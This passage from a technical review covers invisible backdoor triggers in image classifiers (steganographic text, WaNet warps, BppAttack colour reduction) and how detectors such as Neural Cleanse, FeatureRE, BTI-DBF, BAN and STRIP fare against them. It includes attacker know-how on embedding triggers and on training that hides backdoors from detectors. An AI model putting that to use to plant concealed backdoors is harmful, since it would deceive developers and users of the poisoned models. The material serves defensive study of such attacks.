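Least-significant-bit embedding comes from steganography, the practice of hiding a message in an innocent-looking file. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) used it in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* to plant a backdoor whose trigger is text hidden in the image. They had reason to expect this to work because neural networks were already good at detecting images that contained messages invisible to people.

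The program converts each character of the text into eight bits and overwrites the lowest bit of successive pixel values with these bits. On average, half of the overwritten bits already have the right value, so only about half of these pixel values change. If the text doesn't fit in the lowest bit-plane, the program returns to the start of the image and continues in the second-lowest bit, where each changed bit shifts the pixel value by two.

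A CIFAR-10 image has 32 · 32 · 3 = 3,072 values, so its lowest bit-plane holds 384 characters at 8 bits each. Li and colleagues usually used the word "Apple" repeated 100 times as their trigger. Those 500 characters fill the lowest bit-plane and about 30% of the next one. A greyscale MNIST digit has only 28 · 28 = 784 values, so the same text would fill five bit-planes and part of a sixth. Li and colleagues say that changing more than four makes the difference dramatic, yet they report a similarity of 0.9994 between clean and triggered digits, where 1 means identical. They may have enlarged the digits or stored them as colour images first.

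Longer text takes far fewer passes through the training data to learn. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, a network needed 300 passes to learn a trigger of 200 characters, but only 11 to learn one of 600. The ASR also rose with length, while the similarity to the original image fell. The 200-character text covers about half of the lowest bit-plane, while the 600-character text covers all of it and more than half of the second, so it changes more values, some of them by a larger amount.

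In most of their experiments, Li and colleagues followed the narrower scheme of BadNets and retrained a network for each pair of source and target class. On MNIST, results varied considerably across the 90 pairs. The lowest ASR was 68.22%, for getting a 2 classified as a 6, and in the worst case clean accuracy fell from 99.5% to 96.19%, which a buyer could notice. Li and colleagues suggest a longer text for the difficult pairs. On CIFAR-10, they report high ASRs for all 90 pairs.

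On traffic signs, the three pairs tested had ASRs between 92.59% and 98.89%. In a control, training images had the same false labels but no embedded text, and the ASR was at most 2.05%. The network must therefore have used the altered bits. The share of source-class images that had to be poisoned depended strongly on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, 4% was enough for an ASR of 96.6%, but the traffic signs required 22% for 95.11%.

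The embedded text worked as a trigger even though a message in the lowest bit-plane changes pixels about as little as BppAttack does at seven bits, where BppAttack became less reliable. This may be because the text puts the same bits in the same places in every image, giving the network a fixed arrangement to learn, while rounding leaves a different pattern in each image. The comparison is rough because the two attacks used different training methods and the longer texts also reached the second-lowest bit.

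Both triggers depend on nearly exact pixel values, so the attacker has to deliver the image in a lossless format such as PNG, without resizing it. JPEG compression changes pixel values. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, which overwrites an embedded message and produces values between BppAttack's 32 levels. WaNet's trigger still worked in photographs of a screen because the warp moves the edges in the image. An attacker has much less reason to expect either bit-based trigger to survive being photographed, and a service that recompresses or resizes every upload may weaken these triggers even if it doesn't check for them.

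## Imperceptibility, and what inspection of pixels can still find

An "invisible" trigger can be one that people do not notice, one that changes the picture little by some numerical measure, or one that no computation on the pixels can detect. Taken literally, the third description is false for both WaNet and BppAttack, because the backdoored network is itself a computation on the pixels, and it recognises the trigger more than 98% of the time in all-to-one attacks. The practical question is whether a defender who has only the picture and does not know the trigger can recognise it too.

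### What people notice

Nguyen and Tran picked 25 GTSRB images at random, made a triggered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. They explained the attack to 40 people, who then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers per attack. Wang and colleagues repeated the study and added BppAttack. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Trigger | First study: triggered | First study: clean | First study: all | Second study: triggered | Second study: clean | Second study: all |
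|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Faint overlaid image | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Wavy stripes (SIG) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Fake reflection (ReFool) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
| WaNet | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 | 42.0 | 21.8 | 30.9 |
| BppAttack | – | – | – | 50.7 | 48.1 | 49.4 |

In the first study, participants flagged 61.4% of the WaNet images and 17.4% of the clean ones. That is poor for a detector but much better than guessing, which would be wrong half the time, so WaNet's trigger is hard to see but not invisible. The second study gave a similar result, although its overall figure for WaNet should be 31.9% if the two halves were equal in size, as the design implies.

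With BppAttack, participants flagged 49.3% of the triggered images and 48.1% of the clean ones, so there is no sign that they could tell the two apart. The margin of error would be about two percentage points either way if all 2,000 answers were independent, but it is wider because the same 40 people each judged the same 50 pictures.

In two of the WaNet images that people detected most often, the shape of the traffic sign revealed the trigger. One circular sign was not quite round, and the other sign's right edge was slightly curved. Warping is easy to notice on traffic signs because everyone knows what shape they should be. A slight warp would probably be harder to spot in a picture of a frog.

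BppAttack's trigger may be especially hard to see in small pictures of signs. Dithering leaves a fine speckle that shows most in large smooth areas, and the GTSRB networks used pictures only 32 pixels wide, which have few such areas. Neither paper reports how large the pictures appeared on the screen or how long people could look at them. The 49.4% result is therefore weak evidence of how visible the trigger would be in a large photograph with a clear sky.

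Participants also had help that a real reviewer would not have. They knew what kind of change to look for, and each triggered image was in the same set as its original, so an attentive participant could compare the two. Someone who checks uploads without expecting an attack would probably miss more triggered images.

### Distance from the original

Papers on backdoors often report similarity scores instead of human studies. The most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB):

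PSNR = 10 · log10( 255² / MSE )

where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixel values. A higher PSNR means a smaller difference. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and is 1 for identical images. A third score, LPIPS, compares the activations that the two images produce in a neural network, and a lower value means greater similarity.

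The PSNR of BppAttack's default trigger follows from its rounding rule. The levels are 8.23 units apart, so the rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between −4.1 and 4.1. This gives an MSE of about 8.23² / 12 = 5.6 and a PSNR of about 40.6 dB before dithering.

WaNet has no comparable fixed value, because the same warp changes a picture with many sharp edges far more than a smooth one. Image size also affects the scores. Nguyen and Tran calculated PSNR and LPIPS on images 224 pixels wide, while their networks used images of 28 to 64 pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to be more alike in a larger picture, so a shift of the same number of pixels changes their values less and gives a better score. A score for WaNet is therefore hard to interpret without the image size and the settings k and s.

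Wang and colleagues argue that SSIM and simple pixel distances do not match human vision, and their own use of dithering is a good example. When dithering passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, those neighbours carry the passed-on error in addition to their own. If the errors are independent, the MSE rises by the sum of the squared weights:

(7² + 3² + 5² + 1²) / 16² = 0.33

Dithering increases the mean squared difference by about a third and lowers the PSNR to about 39.4 dB, but it makes the picture look more natural because it removes the colour bands.

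### Difference images and heat maps

Both attack papers print difference images, made by subtracting the original from the triggered copy. To make the differences visible, Nguyen and Tran multiply them by two and Wang and colleagues by five. Both papers use these images to show how faint their triggers are, even when amplified, compared with earlier ones.

A defender needs the original to make such an image. If an attacker has altered a copy of a public dataset, the developer can compare it with the official version, but a service that receives an unfamiliar photograph has no original to subtract. The comparisons of frequency content in *LADDER* (2024) also require each triggered image's clean original. They reveal anomalies left by two other attacks, FTrojan and FIBA, whose triggered images look almost perfect to the eye.

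Grad-CAM needs the model but not the original image. It produces a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the network's answer. It calculates how much each channel of a late convolutional layer affects the score of the chosen class, sums the channels using those effects as weights, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In a network with a patch backdoor, the heat map often has a hot spot on the patch. Februus and SentiNet, two detectors that Wang and colleagues discuss, look for such spots.

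WaNet and BppAttack change the whole image, so a Grad-CAM heat map has no small region to single out. Grad-CAM also usually uses a coarse layer. In the usual ResNet-18 for 32-by-32-pixel images, the last convolutional maps have only 4 by 4 cells, too few to show small changes at edges or a fine speckle. Nguyen and Tran (WaNet) and Wang and colleagues (BppAttack) both found that heat maps from their backdoored networks looked like those from clean ones. Their evidence is a handful of example pictures rather than a detection rate, but the reason for the failure applies to any trigger spread over the whole image.

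### Looking for traces in the frequencies

A trigger that people overlook may still change the statistics of an image. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG uses, expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to pixel-by-pixel alternation (high frequencies). In natural photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so most of the energy is in the low frequencies. The energy at frequency f falls off roughly as 1 / f².

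Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, examined eight triggers and found excess high-frequency energy in all of them. A pasted square adds it through its sharp edges, and blending in an unrelated picture adds it by making neighbouring pixels less alike. In triggers drawn by a generative network, the excess comes from the way such networks enlarge images.

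They then trained a small network to recognise this excess without showing it any of the triggers in the test. Half of its training images were clean, and the other half had one of five random alterations: a white block, a coloured block, a shadow, Gaussian noise or a faint second image. On three datasets, the detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. A detector trained on the pixels themselves did much worse, catching between 0% and 72% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, depending on the trigger. The DCT makes the traces easier for a network to learn, although it adds no information.

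The average does not measure false alarms. Half of the test images were clean, so the false-positive rate (FPR) can be calculated from the published accuracy and true-positive rate (TPR). All figures are percentages.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | TPR, by trigger | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5–100 | about 2 |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 92.6–100 | about 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 96.2–99.99 | about 63 |
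| CIFAR-10, then tuned on 100 clean GTSRB images and 100 altered copies | GTSRB | 45.7–100 | about 17 |

A detector trained on animals and vehicles flags almost two thirds of ordinary traffic signs. Tuning it on 100 clean signs removes most of those false alarms, but also lowers its detection rate for the blended trigger from 96.2% to 45.7%. Even the detector trained on traffic signs from the start flags about 12% of clean ones, which is too many for a system that processes thousands of pictures a day, few of which contain a trigger.

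An attacker can also avoid high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues designed a smooth trigger by repeatedly filtering out fine detail while searching for a pattern that shifts the model's predictions to one class. It reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.25%. The detector recognised this trigger only after further training on images containing it, and then with 82.49% accuracy. That training also improved detection of other filtered triggers, with an average detection rate of 89.37%.

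None of these experiments tested WaNet or BppAttack, so the 98.5% figure doesn't apply to either. The two triggers would probably differ in how easily they are detected, because they change images in different ways. WaNet's interpolation slightly blurs the image, which tends to remove high-frequency energy, so a detector trained to find too much of that energy could easily miss it. A detector that looked for too little would raise many false alarms, because ordinary resizing also blurs images. The clean GTSRB images that Nguyen and Tran used, for example, had been resized to 32 by 32 pixels from originals of up to 250 by 250.

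BppAttack should be easier to find this way, because dithering makes the rounding errors cancel over large areas and leaves them only in the fine detail. Calculated from the standard dithering weights, the added energy is zero at the lowest frequency and 2.25 times that of the rounding error alone in the finest checkerboard pattern. This resembles the weak noise that Zeng and colleagues used in training. But the typical change is under three units out of 255, and the fine detail in a picture of grass or fur is far stronger than that. Only an experiment could show how often the detector would flag these images.

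Newer work has concentrated on other attacks. *Don't FREAK Out* (2023) reports TPRs of 91.20% to 99.80% and FPRs of 1.95% to 7.31% on three attacks that place their triggers in the frequencies of an image. WaNet and BppAttack work differently, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to them.

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, trained a simple linear detector on frequency spectra and tested whether it also worked on other triggers. Their own trigger varies the compression quality across the image in a checkerboard. The detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on triggered images and its accuracy on clean ones, was 71.0% on the 8 by 8 checkerboard it was trained on, 60.5% on a 2 by 2 checkerboard, and 52.5%, close to guessing, on a version of FTrojan. They caution that these results do not rule out a better detector. The results do suggest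 that a defender who trains on one faint trigger should not expect to catch another.

### Counting colour levels

BppAttack leaves a much more specific trace. Wang and colleagues suggest that "color depth checking" could detect it, but they do not test this. Such a check would look for the 32 levels per channel that remain after rounding, with or without dithering.

The simplest check counts the distinct values in each channel. It would catch the default trigger in an unaltered file, but it would also flag logos, screenshots, scanned text and other images with few colours. It would flag some ordinary photographs too, such as a foggy scene whose values all lie between 100 and 130, which has at most 31 levels per channel.

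A better check is whether all the values present are ones that the attack produces. The attack's 32 levels are one eighth of the 256 possible values, so if a channel of a clean picture contained only 20 unrelated values, the chance that all of them would lie on those levels is (1/8)²⁰, less than one in a quintillion. Pixel values in real images are not independent, but a normal photograph contains many more than 20 distinct values. The foggy scene would pass this check. A black-and-white drawing would still fail, since 0 and 255 are both among the 32 levels, so the check should also require a reasonable number of different levels before flagging an image.

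Some false alarms would remain, because certain older image formats and displays use five bits per channel, and converting such a picture to eight bits gives nearly the same 32 levels. An attacker could also choose another bit depth, so the defender would have to test the levels for each one. At six bits, the levels make up a quarter of all values, which is still few enough to distinguish an ordinary photograph from a bit-reduced one.

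The greater weakness is that neither version of the check works after JPEG compression or resizing, which move pixel values off the 32 levels. Experiments with compressed data suggest that the trigger may sometimes survive this processing, in which case the check would miss it.

Li, Chen and Chen resized all images to 64 by 64 pixels, compressed both the clean and the triggered ones, and trained networks on the compressed images. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five compression methods.

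| Compression method | WaNet | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG 2000 | 75.09 | 48.27 |
| BPG | 76.97 | 44.97 |
| Mbt-2018 (neural network) | 77.58 | 44.17 |
| Cheng-2020 (neural network) | 77.32 | 43.73 |
| ELIC (neural network) | 78.32 | 46.73 |

Both attacks weaken considerably, BppAttack more than WaNet, as expected from how the triggers work. But an ASR above 40% means the network still learned to recognise many triggered images after compression had disturbed the 32 exact levels. The result depends heavily on the network. With MobileNetV2 and the Mbt-2018 method, the ASR was only 16.74% for WaNet and 13.07% for BppAttack.

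The failed triggers also lowered clean accuracy, which a developer might notice. With ResNet-18 and Mbt-2018, clean accuracy was 84.72% for WaNet and 88.03% for BppAttack, compared with 93.57% without an attack. A likely reason is that compression made some triggered images almost indistinguishable from clean ones, so their false labels acted as ordinary labelling mistakes.

These experiments model an attacker who only supplies data. They do not show what happens when a network trained on uncompressed triggers later receives a triggered JPEG, which is the more relevant case for the original attacks. The ASR could be lower in that case, because the network has never seen a compressed trigger. But an attacker who controls training can include compressed examples, and Li and colleagues cite several attacks that withstand compression by altering the training process. A BppAttack model trained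 with compressed examples might respond to triggered files that a colour-depth check would not flag.

A service could therefore run the check on each file as it arrives, before resizing or recompressing it. This would catch the default trigger in a PNG, but not in a file the attacker had already saved as a JPEG.

Defenders can also disturb the pixels of every image without trying to decide which images carry a trigger. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes both WaNet and BppAttack as low-visibility triggers that light noise can disrupt. The last stage of its method adds such noise to each image, then restores the lost detail in 20 steps with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. It needs no access to the classifier, so a customer of an online service could use it. However, clean images lose some detail, and the customer never learns whether the model has a backdoor.

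## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A customer who receives a finished model has no triggered images to examine, but can try to work out the trigger from the model. This is called trigger inversion. The customer takes a few clean images and uses optimisation to search for a change that makes the model assign them all to one class.

Finding such a change proves little by itself, because such changes exist for every classifier. A clean network will classify any picture as "airplane" if someone pastes a large enough airplane over it. Each method therefore needs a rule for which changes are suspicious, and each rule depends on an assumption about what triggers look like.

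### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse dates from 2019, and Nguyen and Tran call it the first method that could detect backdoored models. It assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed patch, like the one in BadNets, that moves images of every class into the target class. The other classes have no such trigger, so a pattern that moves images into one of them has to cover enough of each image to override its content. The target class should therefore need a much smaller pattern than the rest.

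For each class y_t in turn, Neural Cleanse solves

minimise over m and t: L( f( (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t ), y_t ) + λ · |m|

Here x is a clean image, f is the model and t is a pattern the same size as the image. The mask m holds a number for each pixel, from 0 (keep the image's pixel) to 1 (replace it with the pattern's), and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model predicts y_t. The last term penalises large masks, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The result for each class is roughly the smallest pattern that makes the model assign the clean images to that class.

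The method then compares the mask sizes. For a class with mask size s,

anomaly index = |s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

where the median is taken over all classes and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from it. The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if a class with an unusually small mask has an index above 2.

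Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5, so the first class has an index of 57 / 9.64 = 5.9 and the model fails the test. If that class's mask had size 55 instead of 12, its index would be 1.5 and the model would pass.

The defender compares classes within one model, so they don't need a clean model as a reference. But this only works if one target class stands out from the others, and Nguyen and Tran's all-to-all WaNet models also passed the test.

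### Which assumptions the two triggers break

The Neural Cleanse formula can only describe a fixed pattern that replaces or covers part of the image. WaNet and BppAttack change each image's pixels differently, so no single pattern t reproduces their changes. Both triggers also alter the whole image, while Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small.

Wang and colleagues formally require a model backdoored with BppAttack to give an image its true label even when that image receives the exact pixel changes that the trigger made to another image. A model that meets this requirement has no shared pixel pattern for Neural Cleanse to find.

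The method can still detect a model whose trigger breaks its assumptions, because the search can find any change the network responds to, including ones the attacker never intended. Nguyen and Tran showed this by training WaNet models without noise mode, the extra training on disturbed warps. For the target class "airplane" on CIFAR-10, the pattern that Neural Cleanse found in such a model was a few scattered points, which were enough to imitate the pixel-level traces the network had learned. The pattern for a clean model was much larger, with the shape of an aeroplane, and could override any picture. With noise mode, the pattern looked like the clean model's. The same contrast appeared on MNIST and GTSRB and with a different target class.

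BppAttack gives a similar result. On CIFAR-10, the model that Wang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an anomaly index above 2, but the one trained with contrastive adversarial training did not. In both attacks, then, the special training does much to hide the backdoor from Neural Cleanse.

### Neural Cleanse on larger samples of models

Nguyen and Tran reported that Neural Cleanse missed WaNet on all four datasets and gave the backdoored model a lower anomaly index than the clean one on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In a larger test, reported in *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 20 CIFAR-10 models per attack for each of three convolutional designs (ResNet-18, VGG16 and DenseNet121). This time Neural Cleanse flagged 34 of the 60 WaNet models and none of the 60 clean ones, but only nine of the 60 BppAttack models, all of them VGG16.

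On GTSRB the order was reversed, with 8 of 20 WaNet models and 13 of 20 BppAttack models flagged. That experiment included no clean models, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results for other methods that search for a pattern in the pixels. Of 20 WaNet models trained on CIFAR-10, ABS and DeepInspect each caught 11 and K-arm caught 9. WaNet seems to escape this kind of search only about half the time on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that noise mode discourages pixel-level shortcuts but doesn't rule them out, so some models still learn one.

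Xu and colleagues used the attacks' default settings unless they stated otherwise. For WaNet, these should include noise mode, but they do not confirm that they used it. Their counts also do not show whether Neural Cleanse identified the right target class.

### FeatureRE: a pattern in the activations

Wang, Mei and colleagues proposed FeatureRE, which looks for the shared pattern inside the network instead of in the pixels. Its five authors include all three designers of BppAttack. A trigger has to work whatever the picture shows, so they expected some activations to be nearly the same in all triggered images, while the others still depend on the picture. Fixing some activations and leaving the rest free confines the triggered images to a hyperplane, a flat slice of feature space.

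They checked this on CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor, including WaNet. In each model they picked the 3% of neurons that contributed most to the backdoor and plotted how strongly those neurons responded. Most triggered images produced similar values, and clean images did not.

FeatureRE cuts the network in two at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into activations, and the second, B, turns activations into a label. The search has two unknowns: a mask m over the activations and a function F that alters images. F is a U-Net, a network whose output is another image of the same size, so it can represent a warp or a change of colour as well as a patch. The method solves

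minimise over F and m: L( B( (1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t ), y_t )

where a is the activations of a clean image and t is the average of m ⊙ A(F(x)) over the altered images. In words, it overwrites some of a clean image's activations with values typical of altered images and checks whether the rest of the network then answers y_t.

A U-Net is flexible enough to fool an honest network too, by making a separate adversarial example out of each picture. Three limits are meant to prevent this:

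- The altered image must stay close to the original, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 on the scale of the preprocessed images.
- The activations under the mask must be nearly the same for all altered images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the activations. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, whose last convolutional layer has 512 · 4 · 4 = 8,192 of them, that is about 410.

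FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 80% of images. Because this threshold is fixed, no class has to stand out from the others. In the developers' test, the method detected nine of ten all-to-all models with a BadNets trigger, although Xu and Koffas list it as not covering that scheme.

With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 WaNet models on CIFAR-10, eight of ten on GTSRB and nine of ten on MNIST. It wrongly flagged two of 40 clean models. On two smaller network designs, it detected 17 of 20 and 18 of 20, with no false alarms. Its accuracy fell considerably with fewer than ten images per class. The paper does not report a test on BppAttack.

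In tests on a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image, raising the first limit from 0.15 to 0.35 increased the number of backdoored models caught from 19 to 20 of 20, but also increased false alarms from one to three of 20. Lowering it to 0.05 removed the false alarms but left two backdoored models undetected.

An attacker who knows how FeatureRE works can also train against it. Wang, Mei and colleagues added a training objective that mixed the backdoor's activations with ordinary ones, and FeatureRE's accuracy at telling backdoored from clean models dropped from 98% to 65%. The backdoored models also had lower clean accuracy than ordinary BadNets models (87.36% compared with 94.34%) and a lower attack success rate (93.67% compared with 99.98%). A customer who knows what accuracy to expect on CIFAR-10 might notice the seven-point loss in clean accuracy.

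### UNICORN: learning where to look

FeatureRE still has to assume the trigger is simple in the activations. UNICORN, published in 2023 by four of the same authors, searches for a suitable space as well as the trigger. It learns an invertible transformation that converts an image into another representation, looks for the trigger there, and converts the result back into an image. A warp that is complicated in pixel terms may be simple in a suitable representation, and the same could be true of BppAttack's rounding. UNICORN describes triggers like BppAttack's as belonging to a "numerical space".

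Because the search has this freedom, it also finds triggers in clean models. When Xu and colleagues ran UNICORN with its default settings, the triggers it recovered could mislead any model, so it reported every clean model as backdoored. They changed the limits to get usable results. In their later comparison, Xu and Koffas found that it tended to report every class as a target, even on models trained only on clean data.

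### BTI-DBF: separating the features first

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE repeat their search for every possible target class, which becomes slow when there are hundreds. BTI-DBF (2024) avoids this by first separating the features that the model uses for correct answers from those that serve the backdoor. It learns a mask m over the activations g(x) that reach the final classification layer f_L:

minimise over m: L( f_L( g(x) ⊙ m ), y ) − L( f_L( g(x) ⊙ (1 − m) ), y )

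where y is the true label. The features inside the mask should give the right answer and those outside it a wrong one. The method then trains a generator that alters images so that the features inside the mask stay the same and those outside change as much as possible. The search does not need a target class.

Xu and colleagues found a flaw in the first step. Nothing in the formula keeps the mask small, so the easiest solution is often to put almost everything inside it. The features outside are then nearly all zero, and the classification layer produces the same output for every picture. In their BadNets model, the mask's size was 8,054 out of a maximum of 8,192.

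Setting all the features to zero also produces a high loss, which can look like evidence of a backdoor. A model that has no information and gives each of ten classes an equal probability has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. In one reported example, the loss outside the mask was also 2.30 when the mask was almost full.

They fix this by adding a penalty on the mask's size. The table shows how many of 20 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 the original and repaired versions each flagged.

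| Models | Original BTI-DBF | Repaired BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets | 5 | 18 |
| WaNet | 7 | 18 |
| BppAttack | 20 | 20 |

The original method detected every BppAttack model, apparently because that backdoor's features are distinct enough that the mask leaves them out even without a penalty. In the BppAttack model that Xu and colleagues measured, the unpenalised mask had a size of 7,260, and the loss on the features outside it was 2.78, well above the loss from guessing. Those features were therefore pushing the model towards wrong answers. For WaNet the loss was 2.39, only slightly above guessing, which is consistent with the original method's poorer result on WaNet.

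The penalty's weight has to be chosen carefully. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 0.8 in one example, the size of the mask fell from 7,898 to 597. They used 0.75.

### BAN: disturbing the weights

BAN, a method by Xu and colleagues, looks for a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. It changes the model's weights slightly and checks which classes the model wrongly predicts. These errors should be spread over many classes in a clean network, but a weight change that activates a backdoor makes the network classify many clean images as the target class.

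1. Multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and use projected gradient descent to find the values of δ and ξ that raise the loss on clean images the most. On CIFAR-10 neither may exceed 0.3, so weights change by at most 30%.
2. Learn a mask over the last features, as in the repaired BTI-DBF.
3. Run clean images through the disturbed network using only the features outside the mask, and count how many end up in each class.

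Xu and colleagues added the mask because results with the noise alone varied a lot between searches. In a test on a small network without convolutions, the final count for the target class was 3,607 of 5,000 clean images in a BadNets model and 419 in a clean model. An even spread over ten classes would give 500. For all-to-all attacks, the defender examines the mistakes on each true class separately.

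The method needs 1% of the training data and no search over target classes. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 it took 56 seconds, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. On ImageNet200 it took about 19 minutes, while Xu and colleagues estimate that FeatureRE would take more than 400 hours.

### The methods compared on WaNet and BppAttack

The *BAN* experiments ran all the methods on the same CIFAR-10 models, so the results can be compared directly. The table adds up the results for the three network designs, with 60 models in each column.

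| Method | WaNet models flagged | BppAttack models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 34 (57%) | 9 (15%) | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 47 (78%) | 33 (55%) | 10 (17%) |
| UNICORN | 55 (92%) | 40 (67%) | 20 (33%) |
| BTI-DBF, repaired | 48 (80%) | 50 (83%) | 9 (15%) |
| BAN | 59 (98%) | 58 (97%) | 0 |

UNICORN flagged 92% of the WaNet models, but it also flagged a third of the clean ones. On DenseNet121 it flagged eight of 20 BppAttack models and eight of 20 clean ones, so it did not distinguish between them. FeatureRE had a similar problem on VGG16, where it flagged five BppAttack models and three clean ones.

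BAN did best on both triggers, but its own developers ran the comparison, and they had to retune two of the competing methods. FeatureRE's default settings failed in their tests even on BadNets, so they loosened its limits. On ResNet-18 it then caught 15 of 20 WaNet models, with two false alarms on 20 clean ones. FeatureRE's developers had reported somewhat better results, with 18 caught and one false alarm. An independent test could narrow the gap between the methods. No false alarms on 60 clean models is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%, which would matter to anyone screening thousands of models.

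BAN's results held on other datasets. On GTSRB, it caught all 20 WaNet and all 20 BppAttack models. It also caught all ten WaNet models on each of two larger datasets, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200, with no false alarms on a total of 20 clean models. The repaired BTI-DBF caught only six of the ten WaNet models on Tiny ImageNet. Xu and colleagues did not test detection of BppAttack on the two larger datasets.

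### Faint triggers and strong features

The original BTI-DBF flagged all 20 BppAttack models but only five of the 20 BadNets models, although BadNets has the more visible trigger. Xu and Koffas suggest that a trigger which barely changes the pixels must produce a strong response inside the network to outweigh the rest of the image. They separated the features of 12 existing attacks with a penalised mask, and WaNet and BppAttack had some of the most prominent backdoor features. The faintness that hides these triggers from people may therefore help some detectors that look inside the model. But across the three network designs, FeatureRE, UNICORN, the repaired BTI-DBF and BAN each flagged more BadNets models than BppAttack models.

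Any such advantage depends on how the attacker trains the network. Xu and Koffas also built an attack, Grond, which combines a faint trigger with training that spreads the backdoor over many neurons. They trained 20 models at each of three poisoning rates and ran five detectors on them. FeatureRE and UNICORN flagged none, and Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF flagged at most five of 20 at any poisoning rate. BAN was not one of the five, but in a related test they added noise of up to 0.3 to the batch normalisation weights. Clean accuracy fell to 90.05% in a Grond model and 91.21% in a clean one, a difference too small to tell them apart.

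These results may not extend fully to WaNet and BppAttack. When Xu and Koffas applied the same kind of training to existing attacks, it only slightly improved these two attacks' resistance to a pruning method. They think both depend too heavily on prominent features to work without them.

Trigger recovery also generally works less well when a backdoor fires less reliably. However, Xu and colleagues say that BAN detected all their backdoored Swin transformers, a type of vision transformer, even though the ASR was only 31.03% for WaNet and 63.74% for BppAttack. They don't give the number of models or a false-alarm rate for that test.

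Many developers compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which can affect the detection result even when the backdoor's design is unchanged. With four-bit weights, Neural Cleanse still worked on GTSRB but failed on CIFAR-10. A defender who has both the original and the compressed model should therefore test both, and one who has only the compressed model should not treat a pass as strong evidence that it is clean.

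## Separating triggered images by how the model responds to them

A backdoored network may label both a real aeroplane and a triggered frog as "airplane". The activations behind the two predictions usually differ, as does how each prediction changes when the defender disturbs the image or the network. Even though triggered and clean images look alike, a defender can separate them if some measurement of the model's outputs or activations takes clearly different values for the two groups. Trigger inversion through features relies on the same difference, but the detectors in this section score individual images without reconstructing a trigger.

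Whether triggered images can be separated from clean ones depends on what is measured, so one detector's failure doesn't show that the next will fail. Two early detectors, STRIP and spectral signatures, failed to detect WaNet, but several later measurements separate its images well.

### STRIP: blending the image with others

STRIP dates from 2019 and assumes that a trigger still works when another picture lies over it. The defender blends the incoming image with each of N clean images from different classes, runs the blends through the model and averages the entropy of the outputs:

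H = −(1/N) · Σ_n Σ_c p_c(n) · log2 p_c(n)

where p_c(n) is the probability that the model gives to class c for blend n. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain, and 3.32 if it gives ten classes equal probability. Blends of a clean image usually confuse the model. A BadNets patch keeps pulling the blends into the target class, so the entropy stays low and STRIP flags the image.

A patch survives blending because it stays in the same corner at reduced contrast, but a warp survives less well. If the defender blends a warped image of a frog equally with an image of a ship, the frog's displaced edges lose half their contrast and the ship adds unwarped edges. Blending also destroys BppAttack's colour levels. For example, averaging a pixel value of 140 with one of 77 gives 108.5, which lies between the permitted levels of 107 and 115.

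Nguyen and Tran found that the entropies of WaNet images were in the same range as those of clean images. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) later ran STRIP on poisoned CIFAR-10 training sets. In the BadNets set, it flagged every poisoned image and 11.3% of the clean ones. In the WaNet set, it flagged only 5.0% of the poisoned images, a lower rate than the 10.1% for clean images. WaNet's noise mode may contribute, because it trains the network to ignore disturbed warps, and STRIP's blending disturbs the warp.

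### Spectral signatures: the direction of greatest variation

Spectral signatures are a way to find poisoned images in a training set. For all images with the same label, the defender collects the activations h of a late layer, subtracts their mean μ, and finds the direction v along which they vary most. Each image's score is

score = | (h − μ) · v |

and the defender removes the images with the highest scores. If the triggered images form a group of their own, the gap between the two groups should stretch the activations in that direction, and v should point along it.

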